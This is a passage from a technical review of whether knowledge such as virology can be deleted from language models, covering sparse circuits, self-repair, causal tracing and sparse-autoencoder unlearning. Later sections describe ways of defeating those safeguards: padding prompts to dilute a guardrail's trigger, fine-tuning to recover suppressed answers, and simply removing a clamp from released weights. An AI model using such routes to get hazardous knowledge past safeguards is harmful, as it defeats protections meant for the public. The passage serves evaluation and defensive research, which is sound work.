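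Circuit size also depends on how the researcher switches nodes off. Drori found that setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average. With averages, he needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

Activation sparsity can also produce small circuits, without weight sparsity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used it in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active on any token. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, such as "eat" at the end of a sentence about a hungry boy. However, each of these circuits explains only one prompt, while Gao and colleagues looked for a single circuit that handles every prompt in a task.

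The circuits were both sufficient (the model could still do the task with everything else ablated) and necessary (ablating only the circuit made the model much worse at it). The necessity test makes it less likely that the network has a second way to do the task, which sufficiency alone would not rule out.

The necessity test is also a small deletion, and the closest the study comes to removing a capability. But Gao and colleagues measured the damage right after the deletion and did not test whether the model could relearn the capability, so their result does not show whether the capability was removed or only suppressed.

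### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks is the cleanest in the study, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. In these examples, the opening mark always comes directly after a bracket, and the two characters form one token. The circuit has two neurons. The quote detector is positive for both kinds of mark, and the type neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

The attention head in layer 10 multiplies a number at the current position, the query, by a number at each earlier position, the key. The higher the product, the more attention that earlier position receives. The head then averages a third number, the value, across positions, weighted by attention. The quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value.

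Suppose the product of query and key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the product, so the quotation mark has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the other tokens have a weight of 1 each. The quotation mark therefore receives 148/168, or 88%, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is +0.88 or −0.88, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

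The query is almost constant, so the description can leave it out. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number across the whole range of training text, the model's loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set the query to zero.

They also checked whether the parts of the circuit mean the same thing outside the task. One channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and close to zero everywhere else in the training data. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and some of the other nodes have more than one meaning.

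The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Gao and colleagues take the low total of 41 as a hopeful sign that someone could find the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. This would help an inspector look for knowledge that nobody has thought to test for. A developer who deleted the circuit by removing all four components would also cut the other 32 edges and lose whatever else those edges do. Cutting only the circuit's 9 edges would avoid this, but the components would stay in place and further training could reconnect them.

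### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. Two are needed if the list sits inside another list. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these together into an "open bracket" signal and, because it attends equally to every token, averages the signal over all the text so far. The average indicates how deeply the list is nested. If it exceeds a threshold, a head in layer 4 makes the model output a double bracket.

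Because the model averages open brackets over the text instead of counting them, Gao and colleagues could predict where it would go wrong. For example, ten tokens with one open bracket average 0.1 and ten with two average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, since two open brackets in 12 tokens average 0.17.

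Both mistakes occurred. Gao and colleagues got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by adding a code comment. The model also failed on long nested lists, and the failures varied with the strength of the signal in the channel that carries the average. They saw the long-list failure in the full, unpruned model and then in dense models of similar ability. They had used an explanation worked out from one set of prompts to predict errors on prompts they had never tried. This is the advantage that readable models are supposed to have over behavioural tests, shown here on a small scale.

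The bracket circuit is much less self-contained than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

Gao and colleagues left some parts out of their account partly because they were duplicates. A head in layer 3 performs essentially the same computation as the one in layer 2, and another head in that layer copies its result, so they removed layer 3 and turned up the signal from layer 2 to compensate. This is reasonable for explaining how the model counts brackets, but someone who wanted to delete the ability would have to deal with every copy.

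A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, falls between the other two. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The seven channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Each of the three circuits took a researcher roughly a day, and Gao and colleagues had picked them because they looked simple. They report that in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models.

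### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some of the weights do for one task. It does not explain what those weights do on other text, or what the weights outside any known circuit do. An inspector would need to know both to establish that a model contains no virology. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how many weights have a simple explanation that holds across all of a model's training text.

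Researchers set a single weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and note the passages where its predictions change most. They give those passages to another language model, which writes up to 100 short programs as candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. One program might test whether the current token is `import` or `from`. Each candidate is then checked in two ways.

The recovery check switches the weight back on only where the description says it matters. If the description is right, this should undo nearly all the damage. The inverse check switches the weight back on everywhere else, which should undo almost none of it. Let L₀ be the model's loss with the weight intact, L₁ the loss with the weight removed, and L the loss with the weight partly restored. The share of damage undone in either check is

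1 − (L − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.341, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.349, so the inverse is 10%. A description passes if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise "always" would score perfectly for every weight. A description that picked half the positions at random would score about 50% on both checks and fail.

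Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models: the OpenAI code model (about 99% of weights at zero), Drori's sparse story model (about 98%), Drori's dense story model, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mixture of text. The first column of results gives the share of weights whose description passed on text not used to write it. The second gives the share that passed reliably in repeat checks on ten further samples.

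| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI code model (sparse) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model (sparse) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model (dense) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Between them, weight sparsity raised the share of reliably explained weights more than sixfold. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

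Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Among the weights with the largest effect on predictions, about a quarter had a reliable description. An inspector looking for hidden knowledge cares about the nonzero weights, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly point out that zero weights need no explanation, and that counting them means the great majority of the parameters in the sparse models are accounted for.

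The true share of explainable weights may be higher, because the descriptions can refer only to the tokens near a given position. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit affects tokens inside an open string, which no description based on the current token alone could capture. The best attempt scored −0.98, where 0.75 is a pass. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also refer to the eight preceding tokens. A weight that matters when the text is about viruses would be even harder to describe using only nearby tokens. A description that passes also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

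The study also shows that the usual label for a neuron can be incomplete. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Of its 86 incoming weights, 66 had effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, six respond to speech verbs, three lower the neuron's activation on words such as "thought" and "believed", seven respond to commas and full stops, and the remaining four have narrower roles. Deleting the neuron to remove speech verbs would also disrupt its other functions. With so few connections, a developer could see those functions first and might cut only the six speech-verb weights.

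### Algorithms and bodies of knowledge

OpenAI accurately describes its 20 tasks as simple and algorithmic. The model closes a string by finding a symbol and copying it, and closes a list by making a rough count. The prompt contains the information it needs, and one small circuit handles every case of a task because the rule doesn't depend on what the string or list contains.

Factual knowledge is different because no model can work out a founding date from the question, so the answer has to be stored in the weights. A field like virology has many thousands of such facts. They follow no common rule that a nine-edge circuit could carry out, and finding the circuit for one fact would not give a developer the circuit for the next. A sparse model might store related facts close together, or give them shared parts that a developer could remove in one go, but the experiments on Python syntax cannot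 show whether it would.

A few of the tasks involve some stored knowledge. In one of OpenAI's, the model has to judge from a file's name whether a program will read the file or write to it. Drori's pronoun tasks depend on knowing whether each of ten first names is male or female. In the pronoun circuit he describes, all of this knowledge passes through two attention channels, one for each gender. This is an encouraging sign that a sparse model can gather related facts in one place. But the circuit covers only ten facts with two possible answers, and Drori did not try deleting them to see whether they came back.

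The most obvious store of memorised material in OpenAI's models is the table of token pairs, which Gao and colleagues added so that the sparse weights would not have to hold that material. The models were also trained only on Python, so they contain no virology knowledge to remove, and a test such as WMDP would be meaningless for them.

### The missing deletion experiment

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that deletes a domain of knowledge from a model trained to be weight-sparse. Such an experiment would need a sparse model that had learned a set of independent facts. Researchers could look for the circuit behind some of those facts, delete it, and then run Deeb and Roger's relearning test, using a sparse model trained on filtered data as the baseline. The experiment doesn't require a large model, and Drori's story models might be big enough.

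The nearest published work concerns ordinary models made sparse after training. Developers often prune a finished model, setting its less important weights to zero, to make it cheaper to run. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied how pruning affects unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B. It tested three unlearning methods with three pruning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors. In every combination, unlearning worked less well as the share of zero weights rose.

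In one example, unlearning made the model give a wrong name for an author born in Baghdad in 1934. When Wang and colleagues pruned the model, it gave the right name again. The knowledge had evidently survived the unlearning, and pruning had removed some of what was hiding it. This is a single case, but it suggests that developers should repeat any test of removal after compressing a model.

Wang and colleagues attribute the general decline to a shortage of adjustable weights. The earlier unlearning methods spread small changes over the whole network, but the pruned weights have to stay at zero. Their own method concentrates the changes on the surviving weights that matter most for the forget data. They report that it works considerably better on sparse models than the earlier methods.

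A pruned Llama is a poor substitute for the models that Gao and colleagues trained, because it learned its facts as a dense network. Dense training encourages facts to overlap, and pruning removed connections without rearranging the rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether knowledge could be removed cleanly from a model that was sparse while it learned. They do show that having many zero weights is not enough to make unlearning easier.

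## Does finding a circuit show where all of the knowledge is?

The missing experiment would delete a circuit and treat the model's failure to produce the facts as evidence that they were removed. This assumes that because the circuit can perform the task alone, the full model uses it for the task. It also assumes that no other part of the model can do the task, so that deleting the circuit removes the ability for every phrasing of the question and leaves nothing that would let the model relearn it quickly. Pruning tests only whether the circuit can perform the task alone, so the other claims need their own evidence.

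### Two paths to one answer

Suppose a model can answer a virology question through two separate paths, A and B. Each path adds 4 to the logit of the right answer (the score that the model converts into a probability), and the only rival answer stays at 0. If the right answer leads by a margin of m, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^−m).

Removing one path cuts the margin from 8 to 4, but the probability only falls from 99.97% to 98.2%. The loss is then about 0.02, far below the 0.15 at which the search by Gao and colleagues stops. Because the search also penalises every extra node, it will drop one of the paths. The circuit it finds looks complete, but deleting that circuit barely changes the model's answers because the other path remains.

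The second path might instead stay inactive until A fails, or work only when the question is in Finnish. The table gives the probability of the right answer in each case.

| Second path | Full model, English | Only A kept, English | A deleted, English | A deleted, Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Always active | 99.97% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Idle until A fails | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
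| Active only in Finnish | 98.2% | 98.2% | 50% | 98.2% |

Keeping only A gives 98.2% in every row, so a circuit's success on its own doesn't show whether a second path exists. The necessity test, which deletes A and tests the model in English, detects a second path that is always active or that takes over when A is deleted. It misses the path for Finnish, because a model with that path behaves exactly like one with no second path on English prompts.

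The circuits that Gao and colleagues found passed this test, but only on the tasks used to find them. Removing larger, more accurate circuits hurt the models' performance slightly more than removing smaller ones, which suggests that the smallest circuits leave out parts that contribute a little.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

A circuit can also perform a task in a way that the full model does not. In his early-2026 replication, Drori gave the pruning search a nonsense version of his pronoun task, which no model would have learned. The correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" and "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the correct word more than 95% of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few.

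Switching a node off changes the network's result, so a search with enough nodes to choose from can switch off important ones whose effects cancel out in a way that produces the wanted answer. In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting networks into simpler components reported similar problems. Drori also cited earlier studies in which similar searches got good results on image tasks from networks with random weights. Another reader objected that any large random collection will contain something useful by chance, which doesn't make the parts of a trained network meaningless. That objection is fair, but it also means a search can succeed without finding anything that training put there.

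Drori then compared his circuits with the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head attends strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the channels the head copies respond almost only to names. Some nodes had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. One of them separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model does not predict whether a sentence is a question. A developer who deleted that node to stop the full model recognising questions would be removing the wrong component.

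Drori's most direct test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is the pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can answer these by using the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. The full model was right 81% of the time on the same prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second method.

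Drori blames the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They also apply less directly to the original circuits, because he switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He now thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The bracket-counting circuit also correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes, which an unfaithful circuit probably wouldn't do. Still, a small, readable and accurate circuit may not be the one the model uses, in which case deleting it would prove little.

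### Stricter tests of a circuit

One source of false circuits is the layer norm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the next part of the network uses it. Switching off most of a model shrinks the stream, so the final layer norm magnifies what remains. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the circuit keeps two of them. If the final rescaling is now five times stronger, those two nodes have the effect of all ten. When Drori froze the rescaling at its full-model value, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. The circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. He considers freezing the layer norm the right step, but not a complete solution.

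A researcher who studies network components suggested changing the ablations. The tester switches off random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, rather than all of it at once, or uses an adversary to find the subsets that do the most harm. A circuit that works only because the effects of the missing parts cancel exactly will then fail. An adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual prompts, so the researcher's team makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts.

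Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is even stricter. Gao and colleagues describe it as two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, giving that node any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either. In the string-closing circuit, a tester would swap the type neuron's value on one double quote for its value on another, and fill the unused neurons with values from unrelated code.

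Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. Some circuits satisfy the first requirement on some tasks, but in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages. They argue that using averages does little damage, because unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That may be true of ablations chosen at random, but pruning searches for the ablations that help, and Drori's nonsense circuit shows that a similar search can find them.

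They also explain why activation patching, a popular alternative, can miss part of a circuit. This method replaces a node's activation with the one from a paired prompt. In the task of tracking whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations therefore changes nothing in the part of the network that copies the name, so the method misses it.

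Any of these stricter tests could miss path B in the two-path example, because path A gives the right answer with a probability of at least 98.2% whether B is on, off or set to a random value. Comparing the margins would show that the circuit accounts for only 4 of the model's 8 points. Another way to find B is to disable both paths and restore them one at a time, since either will bring the answer back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines this restoration with the usual deletion to find what it calls OR gates, and reports that they typically connect backup paths for the same function.

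### Networks that compensate for damage

The idle path is harder to find because it contributes nothing until A is removed. Real models have something like it. Given the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three attention heads to help write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups along with the main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

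Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can be impossible to tell apart from an irrelevant part if researchers measure each part only in the undamaged model. The two can have identical activations and identical effects when ablated. The difference appears only after the main path has gone, so their method measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are missing:

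growth = effect of ablating the head after the main heads have gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model.

Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. However, the method needs a known main circuit and finds only backups that matter on the test prompts.

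Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it occurs well beyond one sentence pattern. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Later attention layers then contributed more to the top answer's score, or logit, and later MLP layers that had been lowering that score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 4 points would lower the final score by only about 1.2. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a suspected cause of self-repair that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

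*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair is usually incomplete, but it varies greatly from token to token and sometimes overshoots. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the layer norm, which amplifies the remaining signals after an ablation, as it does in Drori's pruned circuits. So a small drop after deletion doesn't always mean another part of the model holds a copy of the knowledge.

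Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the parts that appear to repair the damage were active all along. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither verdict, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution E of other parts further along the network. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay level and then jump. What they mostly found was a straight line,

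E = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes without the signal and γ is how strongly it responds to it. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the part normally pushes against the signal and stops when the signal disappears.

A model can appear to repair itself after a path is removed, even though no other part has taken over. Suppose path A adds 4 points to the right answer's margin, a counterweight subtracts three-quarters of whatever A adds, and path B adds 2. The margin is 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. Without A, the counterweight subtracts nothing, so the margin falls only to 2. B has not changed, but in this example it still carries enough knowledge to produce the right answer.

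The account by Ahmad and colleagues is new and rests mainly on one kind of task. On the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Whether backups switch on or counterweights weaken, a developer can't use the damage from deleting a part to judge how much knowledge it carries. The studies of self-repair also concern ordinary dense models. The sparse bracket-counting model of Gao and colleagues still had duplicated parts, although a tight limit on connections should discourage them.

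A practical check for remaining knowledge is to delete the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that distinguish living things from objects, and found no compact replacement that worked in any of them. It notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or served a different kind of text.

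### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and showing that the model's answer changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning works for facts. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For example, an undamaged model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the landmark's name reduces this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time, and the layers that raise the probability of "Seattle" the most appear to carry the fact.

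Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. The tracing results did not predict where this would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Knowing a fact's location might matter more for erasing it than for replacing it, so they also tried lowering the probability of the true answer. Across all their editing goals and methods, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

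They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. If so, changing the answer by editing a layer does not show that the fact was stored there, and the original fact may still be elsewhere in the network. They measured success by the model's output, so they could not tell whether a fact had been removed or only suppressed. They also caution that they used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

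Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location does matter when researchers look for the source of a fact instead of the parts with the most effect on the output. They tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on facts about which sport an athlete plays. Early in recall, some MLP layers add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete. Later parts read the sport from that representation to produce an answer. To find those MLP layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from the model's activations and looked for the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

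They edited the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either these early layers or the parts that causal tracing had identified. Both edits changed the answer to the original prompt. When the question became multiple choice, only the edits to the early layers still had a meaningful effect. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the correct sport from the early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. This is an example of a second route to the same fact that appears when the format changes.

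Guo and colleagues also used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the model on half of the athletes and testing it on the rest. As much as 63% of the information came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the early layers. Only this task gave a useful comparison, because the facts were not independent when they edited every player of one sport, and retraining recovered nothing with any method on a second dataset. The edits also taught the model false answers, so the 20% figure might partly reflect how firmly it had learned those answers. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer should delete the place where knowledge enters the computation. The part that turns knowledge into an answer is easier to find, but deleting that part leaves the knowledge available to the rest of the model.

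### When deleting a circuit would count as evidence

A developer who wants to use a deletion as evidence that knowledge is gone should first show that the circuit behaves as it does inside the full model. Its nodes should respond to the same inputs, and its attention heads should attend to the same tokens. This should hold with the layer norms fixed and the rest of the model set to random or adversarial values. The circuit should also account for the full margin of the right answer. Several searches from different starting points should produce circuits that agree on prompts none of the searches used, since the circuits from Drori's 100 runs agreed poorly with one another.

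After deleting the circuit, the developer should search the model again and delete any backups. The developer would stop when the model's score matches that of a sparse model trained on filtered data. Without that comparison, a developer might leave a backup in place or go on deleting general skills that help the model guess. The test questions should include formats, languages and facts that the search did not use.

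The deletion has to change the weights, because anyone who has them can undo a frozen activation. If the edited model matches the model trained on filtered data before and after a relearning test, that is good evidence of removal, within the limits of the test. Gao and colleagues did not search their damaged models for backup circuits, though this would take little compute on models that small.

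## Can sparse features be used to remove knowledge from ordinary models?

Sparse training has so far produced readable circuits only in small models, and the models people use are dense. Researchers can look for readable parts in a dense model by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations, which leaves the model unchanged. Ideally, each SAE feature stands for one concept, so a developer could try to switch off the features for virology. Attempts since 2024 have lowered WMDP scores to near guessing. The earliest methods act only while the model runs, so the knowledge stays in the weights. Some later methods change the weights, but in the only relearning test of such a method described here, accuracy returned to more than half its original level.

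### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations at one point in a model, such as the residual stream at layer 3. For an activation h, the SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present. The function σ sets most of these activations a to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions v, each weighted by its feature's activation. The result ĥ rarely equals h exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error ε, so h = ĥ + ε.

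Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. One of the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active on an average token.

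The earlier two-neuron network, which stored virology, baking and chess at 120 degrees to each other, shows why this might help. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each direction. A text about baking puts the network in the state (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1 for baking and negative numbers for virology and chess, then sets the negative numbers to zero. Switching off the virology feature therefore doesn't change the network's state for this text, whereas deleting the virology direction shortened the baking vector to 0.87 of its length.

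The same example also produces an error. A text about a baker who plays chess gives the state (−1, 0). The encoder outputs 0.5 for baking and 0.5 for chess, and the decoder turns these into (−0.5, 0). The features therefore miss half of the state, (−0.5, 0), which ends up in ε.

### Labelling and choosing features

An SAE's features have no labels at first. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model to describe what the passages have in common. The public website Neuronpedia holds many of these descriptions. Another method, vocabulary projection, lists the tokens whose scores a feature raises or lowers most. For example, a feature in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "terms related to viral infections in mammals" raises the scores of "virus" and "viral".

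Researchers choose which features to remove by comparing each feature's activity on forget data and retain data. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used bioweapons-related biology as forget data and Wikipedia text as retain data. It discarded features that were active on more than a set share of the retain tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget tokens. With a 1% cutoff, a feature active on 3% of forget tokens and 0.1% of retain tokens would be a candidate for removal, but a feature for scientific prose that was active on 10% of forget tokens and 4% of retain tokens would be discarded.

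*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) also used the strength of each feature's activation. It first picked the features with the largest difference between the number of forget tokens and the number of retain tokens they were active on. It then kept those whose total activation was much higher on the forget data. Suppose a formatting feature is active on 50,000 forget tokens and 40,000 retain tokens, with total activations of 100,000 and 80,000. The difference of 10,000 tokens is large, but total activation is only 1.25 times as high on the forget data, so *CRISP* drops the feature.

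### Why switching a feature off was not enough

Farrell and colleagues tested two models of about two billion parameters, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, on the biology questions in WMDP. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

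The first experiment used a single feature in the middle of gemma-2b-it. This feature is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. On a multiple-choice question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, the model gave the right answer, A, with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference.

This result may occur because other features or the reconstruction error carry the same information, or because later layers compensate for the loss, as they do in studies of self-repair.

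Farrell and colleagues then clamped the feature, meaning they held it at a fixed negative value. Clamping a feature from a to −c subtracts (a + c)·v from the model's activation. If a is 10 and c is 20, this subtracts 30v, three times what the feature had contributed. On the bat question, the probability of answer A began to fall at values between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model chose answer C with a probability above 99%. The clamp did no damage on unrelated questions until its value went below −30.

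A model that had never learned the fact would have spread its probability over the four options. This model assigned high probability to a wrong answer, so the clamp had overridden the right answer without making the model ignorant of the fact. Farrell and colleagues distinguish these two outcomes and say it is unclear which is easier to achieve or more desirable.

A single feature affects few questions, but clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it produced WMDP scores similar to RMU's. Clamping hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, although it seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

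Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the direction of each feature mattered. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they clamped a random feature in its place. This worked much less well in gemma-2-2b-it but just as well in gemma-2b-it, so in the latter the chosen features may have served only to trigger a disruption. RMU may work partly in the same way. They cite earlier research that recovered much of the knowledge from an RMU model by removing one direction from its activations.

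### Clamping only on suspicious prompts

Two groups reduced the side effects in 2025 by clamping less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, found that many features are slightly active almost all the time, so they raised the activation threshold for clamping. In their most aggressive version, any suspicious feature triggers a clamp on one other feature, labeled as related to refusal.

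This version lowered Gemma 2 2B's WMDP biology score from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. It removed 94% of the model's margin over guessing on WMDP, but also 12% of its margin on a set of general questions. RMU removed 81% of the WMDP margin and none of the general one. The clamp on the refusal feature doesn't act on any biology feature, so it is very unlikely to be deleting biological knowledge.

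Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, based the decision to clamp features on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the chosen features throughout the prompt. They typically set the threshold so that 95% of the retain texts fall below it, so about one harmless text in 20 still triggers the clamp.

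Gemma-2-2b-it originally answered 522 biology questions correctly in every order of the answer choices. With the guardrails, it still got 29.6% of them right, compared with 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method. It kept 99.3% of its accuracy on general questions. A user might get around the threshold by padding the prompt. If 20 of a question's 50 tokens activate a chosen feature, the share of activating tokens is 40%, but adding 350 tokens of unrelated text would lower it to 5%.

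In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) do not clamp features at all. Their method, ARIA, trains a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise when the model is producing something it should have forgotten. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". They describe this as access control over an unchanged model.

With ARIA, two small models scored 0% on WMDP cybersecurity questions, while their scores on general questions fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. The 0% is far below what guessing would score because the test counts every "I don't know" as wrong. The two models had scored only about 33% and 32% before, so they had little cybersecurity knowledge for ARIA to hide.

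Li and colleagues also compared edited models with a filtered model on TOFU, the benchmark of facts about fictional authors. TOFU's forget-quality score is a p-value for the difference between the edited model and one that never trained on the forgotten authors, so a low score means the two are easy to tell apart. ARIA scored 0.01% and the best weight-changing method scored 3.66%, so by this measure neither came close to the filtered model.

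### Leaving the autoencoder out

These methods run an SAE alongside the model and leave the weights unchanged. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that removing the clamp is trivial for anyone who has the weights. They can just run the original model without the extra code. The methods therefore suppress knowledge without removing it, and they have the same limits as a separate screening classifier.

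Each group tested attacks that leave the safeguard in place. Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a 32-token string that would make the model give a forbidden answer to one randomly chosen question. The attack failed against both their clamp and RMU, and they suspect it was too weak to reveal much. Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts, drew up to 64 answers to each question and fine-tuned the model further. ARIA's score never rose above 0.25%, which implies that the detector stayed attached after fine-tuning.

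Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can fine-tune the model through the developer's interface but cannot change the safeguard. They trained the model for ten rounds on the actual WMDP biology questions. Its score rose slowly when the clamps were active only at test time, but stayed near guessing for about six rounds when they were active during fine-tuning. RMU alone failed quickly, but adding the guardrails kept the score near 25% throughout.

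This result matters for a company that sells fine-tuning but not for a developer who releases the weights. The attack also trained the model on the test questions, so a higher score may only reflect newly learned answers.

### Training the model not to activate the features

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses the SAE only during unlearning and then discards it. It fine-tunes the model to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

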